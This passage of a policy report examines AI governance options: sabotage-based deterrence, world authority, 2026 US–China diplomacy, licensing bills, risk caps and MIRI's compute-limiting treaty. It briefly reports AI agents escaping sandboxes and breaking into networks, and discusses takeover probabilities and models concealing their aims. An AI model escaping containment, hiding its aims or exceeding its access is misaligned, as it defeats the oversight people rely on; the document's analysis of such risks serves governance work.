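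Sabotage may only cause delay. The Stuxnet worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. An AI company whose training run is damaged can go back to a saved copy. If delay is not enough to deter a state that hopes to dominate the world, its rival would have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would carry a much greater danger of war.

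Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. They add that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. Even an imperfect threat would force a racing state to spend money and time protecting its project.

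Defenders of MAIM argue that critics blame it for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. This is a fair point, since states might sabotage each other even without an agreed system. But announcing a threat can commit a government to an attack it would otherwise have avoided.

MAIM can stay stable only if AI projects remain vulnerable. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on the threat of missile strikes. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney therefore lists two measures for people who favour MAIM, which are to build data centres far from cities and military bases and to keep cybersecurity below the highest level. Limiting cybersecurity would also make it easier for criminals or terrorists to steal a model.

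Delaney puts the chance that threats or attacks of this kind will slow AI by at least six months at about 25%. The estimate is the product of a 70% chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it would then disrupt American projects enough to matter, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. These are personal guesses, and changing them changes the result considerably. It would be 51% if all three were 80%, and 12.5% if all three were 50%.

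Delaney thinks such an arrangement could last only if each side could verify what the other was doing. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that verification would make deterrence more stable, and they expect the threat of sabotage to push states into accepting inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat that is supposed to produce them. It would prefer an earlier red line that is easier to observe, such as the concentration of computing power in data centres, which would make deterrence much like enforcing a treaty.

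### Whether only a world authority would be enough

Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for going beyond deals between states. In a 2006 essay, he used the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own supremacy. Such an agency could end arms races because it would have no rivals.

Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives a reason to want an authority above states. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been harmless or useful, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He argues that the present world could not reliably survive a black ball, because states cannot stop everyone who might misuse it and have no dependable way to solve problems that require all of them to act together.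 He concludes that protection against such technologies in general would require far stronger policing and global governance.

The argument applies to superintelligence if a single careless project could endanger everyone, and it gets stronger as more countries become able to run such a project. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aiming at artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. If 37 countries each had a 1% chance a year of building a dangerous system despite an agreement, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 31% a year, compared with 1% if only one country could.

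A world authority would bring its own dangers. Nobody outside it could correct its mistakes, and a tyrant who captured it might rule indefinitely. It might also come about by conquest. Rendall and colleagues observe that a state with a decisive lead in AI could replace anarchy with a hierarchy that it controlled, and that an AI system that escaped control might end up at the top instead.

Parties to a treaty can enforce its rules without any higher authority. If one party cheats, the others can stop complying, and that threat deters cheating. In the top row of the two-state game, where the temptation to race is strongest, a state gets 60 by keeping to an agreement. It gets 80 if it races in secret and the other side doesn't notice in time, and 30 if the other side finds out and races too. Cheating therefore has a higher expected payoff than complying only if the chance of detection in time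 is below 40%.

If inspectors have a 10% chance of detecting a secret project in any given month, they have about a 57% chance of detecting an eight-month project before it finishes, which is enough to deter cheating. If faster research shortens the project to four months, their chance drops to about 34%, and cheating becomes worthwhile. A treaty can therefore enforce itself while secret projects are slow and the other parties can still respond. This stops working once a cheater has won, because the threat to resume racing no longer deters it.

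Better algorithms are likely to weaken treaties in the long run. Rendall and colleagues expect such algorithms to eventually let many actors develop superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make secret projects harder to find. Bostrom's argument would then be much harder to answer. But a world authority does not seem necessary as long as developing superintelligence requires huge data centres in a few countries. The two positions are also more similar than they sound, since Bostrom's definition of a singleton would include a set of global rules with effective enforcement.

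Some cooperation needs no enforcement. No state gains if a rival loses control of its AI, so each has a reason to share what it learns about preventing such a loss. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent unauthorised launches of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed in the same way even if attempts to limit AI fail.

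### Diplomacy in late 2026

Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping discussed AI at two summits in the autumn of 2026. After three days of talks in Washington in September, their governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The channel could ease the security dilemma. If AI agents escaped from a Chinese company and broke into an American military network, a quick explanation through it might keep the United States from treating the break-in as an act of war. But the channel does not limit what either country may build.

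The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi may be sincere, but the country that is behind also has an interest in restraining the one ahead. The two sides did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

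The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how this will work. Such a promise addresses the danger of accidental war more than the danger of losing control of a superintelligence. It is also hard to check, because an outsider cannot see whether an officer thought about a target or just approved what the AI had chosen.

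Smaller groups of countries have acted without the United States and China. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories can still learn from each other's incidents, but the Call does nothing to reassure the United States and China about each other.

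The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wants a broader arrangement. In September he warned that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he urged countries to create a framework with independent oversight for managing AI risks within a year (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He also asked governments to be more open about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

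Shared tests would help with the security dilemma even without an enforcer, because governments that trusted the same results would have less reason to assume the worst about each other's systems. But the Secretary-General cannot compel any state to take part, and Trump rejected global regulation of AI four days before the speech in Barbados.

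## Licensing and risk limits imposed by a state

A state can require a company operating in its territory to get permission before training a dangerous model, which no authority above states can do. Governments already require permission to sell a medicine or run a nuclear reactor. A licence for frontier AI could cover training a model, using it inside the company or releasing it. The licensing authority would decide what to allow and enforce its decisions, neither of which auditors can do.

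When nobody knows whether a model is safe, licensing also makes the company wait until it has convinced the authority that it is. If the government only has a power to block models, the company can go ahead until the government finds enough evidence to stop it. Most current proposals give the government only this weaker power, although people often call them licensing.

### From registration to appeal

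*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes starting with a national registry, because a state cannot control models it does not know about. A developer that wanted to offer a frontier model in a country would tell the registry how much computing power and data it used in training, where the data came from, how it tested the model, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. The model would not have to pass any test. The registry would keep the information confidential, much as tax offices do, and developers would face penalties for fraud or serious omissions.

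Business customers would do much of the enforcement, because they would face penalties for buying an unregistered model, as employers do for failing to check that a new employee may legally work in the country. The state could then oblige every business customer to stop using a model by suspending its registration. Registration would help the state monitor models and enforce its rules, but someone would still have to judge the risk.

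The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, covers the later steps in most detail. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest duties apply only to developers that, over three years, earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. This focus on companies follows the Carnegie Endowment's (2025) argument that frontier AI law should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses.

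These thresholds spare small firms, but the Commerce Department could only raise them, and it will probably need to lower them as algorithms improve. In the framework it published in June, Anthropic (2026) sets the computing threshold ten times lower and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually work better.

A covered company would publish a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. This framework would serve part of the purpose of a safety case. The bill requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard counts harm to outsiders but sets no limit on the chance of disaster. For example, a hypothetical model with $10 trillion of benefits and a 1% chance of doing $100 trillion of damage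 would pass, because its expected damage would be $1 trillion.

The largest developers would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department and give it access to their staff, systems and unredacted records. The verifier would report to the company and the department at the same time, at least every six months. It would lose its licence if a model it had approved fell short of the standard, unless it had warned of the problem. This penalty for missing danger resembles the vigilant incentive that Bova and colleagues found more effective than a bounty. But the company would choose its own verifier, and licensed verifiers would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

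Under the bill, nobody would need approval to release a model. The government could fine a company for breaking its own framework or withholding records from the verifier, but the bill contains no direct penalty for failing to meet the risk standard. Whether a company had to fix the problems a verifier found would depend largely on regulations the department has yet to write.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order would normally extend to later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so the company could not copy its abilities into a new one. A provisional order could take effect at once and last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it.

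The company would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. Except on constitutional claims, no court could intervene until the order became final. A judge could then overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, and it would normally stay in force during the case. METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic, so 45 days is a short time to build a technical case, and the Secretary would have to rely heavily on what the verifier already knew.

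Defying an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day, or $300 million over 30 days, but in Gan's main case, finishing a month later would cost a company worth $1.4 trillion nearly $39 billion. The threat of up to ten years in prison for wilfully breaking an order would probably deter executives more.

### What governments can already do

The bill was still before House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June that also dealt with jobs, cybersecurity and research. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. A controversial part of it would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).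 The July bill would also override state laws on disclosure, audits and incident reporting by frontier developers, with no time limit.

The US government has controlled releases without a new law. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

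This shows that a government can stop a model quickly when it wants to. But companies cannot plan for rules they do not know, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat competing companies alike. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). On 4 December Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed break-ins by their agents. The Commission can use such investigations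 to punish a failure and force repairs, but only after the failure has happened.

### Who has to prove the danger

On 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a legal power to block dangerous AI, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. Anthropic's framework would have applied that power to models posing a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Anthropic later circulated a much narrower draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October.

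*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compare Anthropic's draft AI safety bill with the FRONTIER Act.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessors | The Commerce Department licenses them | They register with the department and certify themselves |
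| Standards for assessors | The department sets and updates them | The department may not set any |
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the department petitions it |
| What the government must show | An imminent catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and imminent risk of similar size, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |
| How a court treats the government's judgement | It overturns a final order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful | It decides every question "without deference" |

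Under Anthropic's draft, the court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects self-certified assessors to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks. Hashim nevertheless finds the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and the risks of automated AI research.

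Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would rewrite the wording in its draft bill that overrides state laws. He also said the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because its ideas about slowing development were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that even as a compromise the draft was a poor template to give Congress. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* repeats a Punchbowl report that another bill, in the Senate, stalled partly because Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions.

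After the events of June, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge between itself and the Commerce Department. But the government would bear the burden of proof, and it might have no evidence to show a court if a model concealed its aims. The FRONTIER Act has a milder version of this problem because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "present or impending". A judge might apply that definition to any model that is dangerous now, or only to one about to cause a disaster.

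### A cap on estimated risk

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the government cap the risk each frontier company may create, even when no disaster is imminent. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the access of an employee at each company. The assessors would estimate the probability that the company's work over a coming period, such as a month, would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company. A company above the cap would have to reduce its risk.

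The company's safety case would therefore have to cover its plans as well as its existing models. It might explain what staff would do if a training run produced a more capable system than they expected, or if they caught a model trying to get unmonitored access to the data centre. Assessors would also want evidence that managers would follow these plans.

A risk limit is attractive because companies could choose how to lower the risk. They might withdraw a model that had misbehaved, pay for more monitoring, or use a safer algorithm that was a tenth as efficient. A limit on computing power would not reward those choices. The AI Futures Project also thinks that giving capability research a fixed share of computing power would produce most of the delay early on, when AI is less dangerous and extra time is less valuable.

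It illustrates the cap with numbers offered only "for the sake of example", which no measurement supports. In the example, AI at full speed takes 18 months to get from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75% chance of an AI takeover (the figures Gan borrowed). A risk cap lowers that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, each would be permitted an average risk of roughly 1% a month.

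A monthly cap also does not limit total risk unless somebody limits how long the dangerous period lasts. Three companies that each run a 1% risk every month reach a combined 40% after about 17 months. If slower development stretched the period to 30 months, the total would be about 60%. Keeping it at 40% would require each company to average below 0.6% a month.

Either figure is extremely high for a safety regulation. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the FAA allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The project's cap reflects what one country might achieve without falling behind, rather than a level anyone would consider safe. The government would tighten the cap if China adopted similar rules and could relax it if China sped up.

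Because a good risk assessment would take time to set up, the proposal also includes rules that auditors could check sooner. The government could pause all work on making models more capable. It could require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish. A company that used that 25% for capability research would pay the full cost and give the results to its rivals. Alternatively, the government could let companies use an AI model in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.

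### Expertise, capture and political misuse

Critics of licensing doubt that officials understand the technology well enough to run a licensing system. OpenAI itself, in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, expects self-improving AI to create problems that existing institutions "are not equipped to address". The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed that framework and found that most of the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors it needs did not exist yet. Higher government salaries would not fully solve the lack of expertise. Hadfield points out that a regulator can test a car by buying one and crashing it, but much of what is known about a frontier model stays inside the company that built it.

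A registry would give officials some of that knowledge and a reason to hire people who could use it. Under a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, federally funded research centres would assess models and government agencies would make the final decision. These centres already work with the agencies and do not depend on AI developers for money, though involving them would take more time. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should start building such capacity before they know how large the danger is, because the work takes so long.

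Companies may also capture the regulator, so that it serves them instead of the public. Axios expected Amodei's proposals to revive accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its dominance. High thresholds reduce this danger by sparing small competitors. But the leaked draft shows that a company may also seek rules that are too weak, and the companies would press the assessors to give low estimates. The US advocacy group ARI (2026) would therefore have the government assign verifiers, as the Gujarat pollution experiment assigned auditors, instead of letting companies choose them. ARI would also have the government do most of the assurance work itself.

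A government could misuse this power by punishing a company it disliked or favouring a friendly one. The AI Futures Project considers this a serious weakness of its own risk cap, because nobody could prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. A rule about shares of computing power is harder to misuse because it applies equally to every company.

Under the House of Representatives bill, the Secretary would have to give reasons in writing, notify Congress within three days and publish final orders. No official, including the president, could use another law to stop a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent a repeat of June's use of export controls if officials gave that reason, but they might cite espionage instead. A hostile Secretary could also keep a model off the market for up to 45 days before a court could review the evidence.

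### Models kept inside a company, and models built abroad

A licence to release models would not have prevented the break-ins of 2026, because they began during testing. Hadfield's off-switch works through customers, so it also would not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption in the EU's AI Act puts such testing outside the Commission's authority, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

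The FRONTIER Act covers development and internal use, and large developers would normally send the government a summary of internal risks every three months. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containment after the attack on Hugging Face. But officials would learn about most internal models from the company or its verifier, so access for inspectors matters more for these models than for products on sale.

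Foreign developers would need a valid registration to sell to businesses in the country, which gives a large market some influence over them but no control over what they train for use at home. The AI Futures Project answers the objection that domestic limits would let China win by arguing that Chinese companies learn much from American models and research, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese companies too. It estimates the American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. American companies could also use that time to protect their models from theft. If these estimates are right, the United States could slow down alone for about a year, but a longer delay would need an agreement with China.

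### A limit on a risk that nobody can measure

A cap on AI risk would depend on people's estimates, whereas a speed limit relies on a measurement that the police and the driver can both read. The choice of assessors might matter more than the choice of cap. Suppose five assessors estimated a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10%. The average is 2.9%, nearly three times a 1% cap. Without the most worried assessor, the average is 1.1%, and the company could comply by making one small improvement. The median of all five estimates is 1%, so the company would already comply if the rule used the median.

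It would take a long time to learn from experience which assessor was right. If three companies each ran a 1% risk of catastrophe every month, there would still be about a 70% chance of getting through a year without one. At a tenth of that risk, the chance would be about 96%. A year without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the companies had met the cap. Assessors could build a track record by forecasting more common events, such as how many agents would escape from their sandboxes in the next quarter. The AI Futures Project would like separate limits for harms of different sizes, which would provide some of the evidence for such a record. Skill at predicting small failures might not extend to takeovers, but assessors who lacked it would deserve little trust when predicting takeovers.

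The cap could still be useful if officials treated it as a requirement to persuade informed outsiders. Companies would have to explain their plans to these outsiders, answer the most worried of them, and change the parts that caused the most concern. The assessors might agree that one plan was safer than another even if their estimates of the risk differed by a factor of ten.

If a law limits risk to 1% and estimates range from 0.1% to 10%, the law must also settle who has the burden of proof. A company that needed a licence would have to wait, because it had not shown that its risk was below 1%. If the government instead had only a power to block, the company could continue until the government showed that the risk was above 1%. When nobody can assess a system well, the burden of proof would decide the outcome more often than the limit itself.

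## An international treaty to halt superintelligence

A treaty could settle the burden of proof in advance by banning every training run above a certain size, whether or not anyone can show that a particular run is dangerous. Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted the most detailed text. They offer its fifteen articles as an illustration for governments to negotiate over and call many of its numbers guesses. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

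Inspectors under the MIRI treaty would count chips and computing operations to keep anyone from building a superintelligent system, so they would never have to judge one. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Their draft therefore limits training computation instead, and presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

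### What the draft bans and what it allows

The draft measures training in computing operations and hardware in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 AI chip. The last column of the table applies the limits to a data centre with 2,000 H100s, which would have cost about $60 million in 2025 and could perform roughly 2 × 10^18 training operations a second.

| Activity | Rule | In the 2,000-chip data centre |
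|---|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned | Runs longer than about 5.9 days |
| Training an existing model further with more than 10^23 operations | Banned | Runs longer than about 14 hours |
| Training with more than 10^22 operations, up to those limits | Needs approval beforehand | Runs longer than about 84 minutes |
| Smaller training runs | Allowed without approval | Runs of up to about 84 minutes |
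| Running existing models | Allowed if monitoring can confirm the use | No time limit |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility | The whole site |

The treaty's upper limit is low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train its V3 model, which was near the frontier when MIRI set the thresholds in August 2025. The FRONTIER Act would apply only to training runs at least 100 times larger than the treaty's limit. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the treaty's limit. The models' owners could keep running them but could not improve them much by further training.

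The treaty's technical body could exempt such things as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests. The draft also encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, as long as the research does not advance general abilities.

### Who would be in charge

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, and its first members would be the United States and China. Both would have to agree on every active decision. A technical body would track chips, classify research and coordinate inspections, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Both countries would also use their own intelligence services to verify compliance, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with them.

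Other states could join, but they would have no vote unless the council admitted them. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that no agreement could work without the two leading AI powers. But it leaves a gap in enforcement, because inspecting a suspected secret site requires the council's consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, closes this gap by creating an international agency with a 15-member council that could order an inspection by majority vote. Neither superpower could protect itself with a veto, though that might make both less willing to sign.

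### One training run under the rules

Suppose a company owns the 2,000-chip data centre and wants to train a general language model with 5 × 10^23 operations, which would take about three days. The site must already be on a register that lists the location, type and number of its chips, and the government must update that register at least every 90 days. The company cannot move chips without approval and 14 days' notice. Broken chips count as working until officials certify that they have been destroyed.

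Before the run, the company's government must give the technical body all the training code, access to all the training data and an estimate of how much computation it will use. An American and a Chinese inspector then go to the site and confirm that the code uses only training methods on an approved list. The run can start only if both approve it in writing. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour.

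If either inspector refuses, the run cannot start. The company's government can raise a dispute, but the council cannot overrule the refusal without the consent of the country that made it. So a European company would need permission from both Washington and Beijing to train a model well below the 2025 frontier. The website version leaves approval to the international agency, and a run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, unless it asks for more time.

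If the company went ahead anyway, its own government would have to stop the run and report it. If that government did nothing or hid the site, another state could demand an explanation. The accused state would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. It would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council ordering an inspection. These deadlines add up to about six days, roughly what 2,000 hidden chips would need to reach the upper limit. Scher and colleagues set that limit below the level they consider dangerous, so crossing it would not by itself be a disaster. But a hidden site with 100,000 chips would reach it in under three hours.

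### Finding the chips

Every limit on training depends on knowing where the chips are. Scher and colleagues propose finding the largest clusters first, because they are the most dangerous and the easiest to see. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. A site that size needs a substation and transmission lines that appear in satellite images, and it gives off a lot of heat. A 2,000-chip site needs only 1.4 megawatts for its chips and is much easier to miss.

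| H100-equivalents in one cluster | Time needed to reach 10^24 operations | Target for registering all such clusters | Most useful evidence for foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, electricity data, sales records, site visits, whistleblowers |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | The same, and monitoring of the black market |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, site visits, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
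| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | The same as for 1,000 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |

For all but the largest clusters, the target date falls just before the cluster could finish a banned run that began on the first day. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it does not match the treaty's text, which gives governments only 120 days to register every cluster above 16 chips. Many governments would probably be in breach as soon as that deadline passed.

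New chips are easier to track than old ones because only a few companies supply the key parts and machines. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in AI chips, two or three companies dominate the supply of the special memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Monitors could follow each chip from these factories to a declared data centre. The treaty would let production continue if chips were tracked this way, though the council could cap production to stop any country from building up a stockpile.

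The existing stock of chips is a problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Some of these may be in ordinary commercial data centres that their owners would declare. But if a government gathered 100,000 of them in one secret place, it could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 12 days.

Whistleblowers matter most for exposing such state projects, since a government can falsify its records and keep foreign inspectors out. A secret data centre needs technicians, suppliers and researchers, and some of them may fear superintelligence. The draft treaty would void their secrecy agreements, ban retaliation and offer them and their families asylum abroad. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can predict how well all this would work against a determined state.

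### Checking what the chips do

After finding a data centre, inspectors would still need to check what its chips are calculating. They could watch the site with tamper-proof cameras, measure its power use, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether they get the same result. They could also make training difficult by limiting the chips to slow cables. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does, so a company with slow cables could serve its customers but not train a new model.

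Site visits, cameras, sales records and satellite images of large sites need no new technology, but reliable remote monitoring does. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips able to resist tampering by a competent state would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress in the year after the estimate was published. Fitting such devices to existing chips might take another year or two. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site. If they could not confirm what the chips were doing, the treaty would require the owner to switch the chips off. All these judgements come from people who want the treaty, and who expect verification to become harder the longer governments wait.

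Delay has already made a halt harder to verify. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. A year later, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. From outside, a data centre where thousands of copies of a model look for better training methods resembles one where they answer customers' questions. Inspectors would therefore have to read or sample what the models were doing, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting a training run and perhaps eventually impossible.

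Old models can also improve without further training, because better ways of prompting them or letting them work longer on a problem may raise their performance considerably. The technical body would test for such gains, but it could do little about models whose weights anyone can already download.

### Why the treaty restricts research

The most obvious technical objection is that better algorithms will make the limits obsolete, and Scher and colleagues agree. The computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen to a third of its previous level each year. If that continued, the largest cluster the treaty could safely leave unmonitored would shrink from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years, and governments would soon have to monitor ordinary computers. On the same trend, a run of 10^24 operations in December 2026 achieves as much as a run more than four times as large did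 in August 2025, so the gap MIRI left below DeepSeek's V3 has already closed.

The draft treaty would also restrict research into better methods for training general models, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work could continue under monitoring and which must stop. Nobody could fund, publish or teach prohibited research. If these rules slowed algorithmic progress to a factor of 1.3 a year, the limit of 16 chips would take more than ten years to shrink to one.

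The research ban therefore makes the hardware limits last, but it is also the hardest part to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. A government could plausibly keep in touch with that many people. American and Chinese officials would interview some of them, monitor where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. A few of them might escape notice if they worked on a different approach to AI with common hardware.

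Sudden algorithmic advances are another danger. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about 7. A discovery of that size would leave the technical body little time to lower its thresholds, and inspectors could not contain the discovery once it had spread.

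### Enforcement and the risk of war

The treaty would give states a reason to join, because only members could own large numbers of AI chips. Members would normally refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to anyone else, although outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries. A member that broke the rules could face extra monitoring, the loss of its hardware, or sanctions.

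If these measures failed, or in an emergency, Article XII would let a member take "Protective Actions" against a project anywhere in the world. They include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to limit civilian harm, explain its actions publicly, and stop once the threat had ended. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

Critics can fairly object that this might start the kind of war a treaty is supposed to prevent. Scher and colleagues reply that states already claim a right to defend themselves, and that clear rules make an attack less likely because everyone knows what will provoke one. They cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither target had nuclear weapons, so a strike on an American or Chinese data centre would be far more dangerous, and a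 country outside the treaty would not have agreed to accept it. The council is supposed to review each action, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could veto a finding against itself.

A state could in theory withdraw from the treaty with a year's notice, but during that year it would have to surrender or disable all its large chip clusters, and it would remain open to attack if it later resumed dangerous work. A government determined to race toward superintelligence would be unlikely to give up its chips first. Scher and colleagues mention stronger precautions that their draft leaves out, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters.

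In the draft, Scher and colleagues chose to keep existing AI chips because people benefit from using them, and they accept that this could let a state that broke the treaty move faster. If governments instead destroyed the chips and dismantled the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. A state that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 chips would need 12 days for a run of 10^26 operations, the same as a secret project, so other governments would have less than two weeks to respond.

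### What nuclear safeguards can and cannot show

Supporters often compare such a treaty to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. The comparison is strongest on inspections. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras, about 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals. Rivals have also accepted intrusive checks under the START treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991. Inspectors made hundreds of site visits in the first few years after it took effect in 1994.

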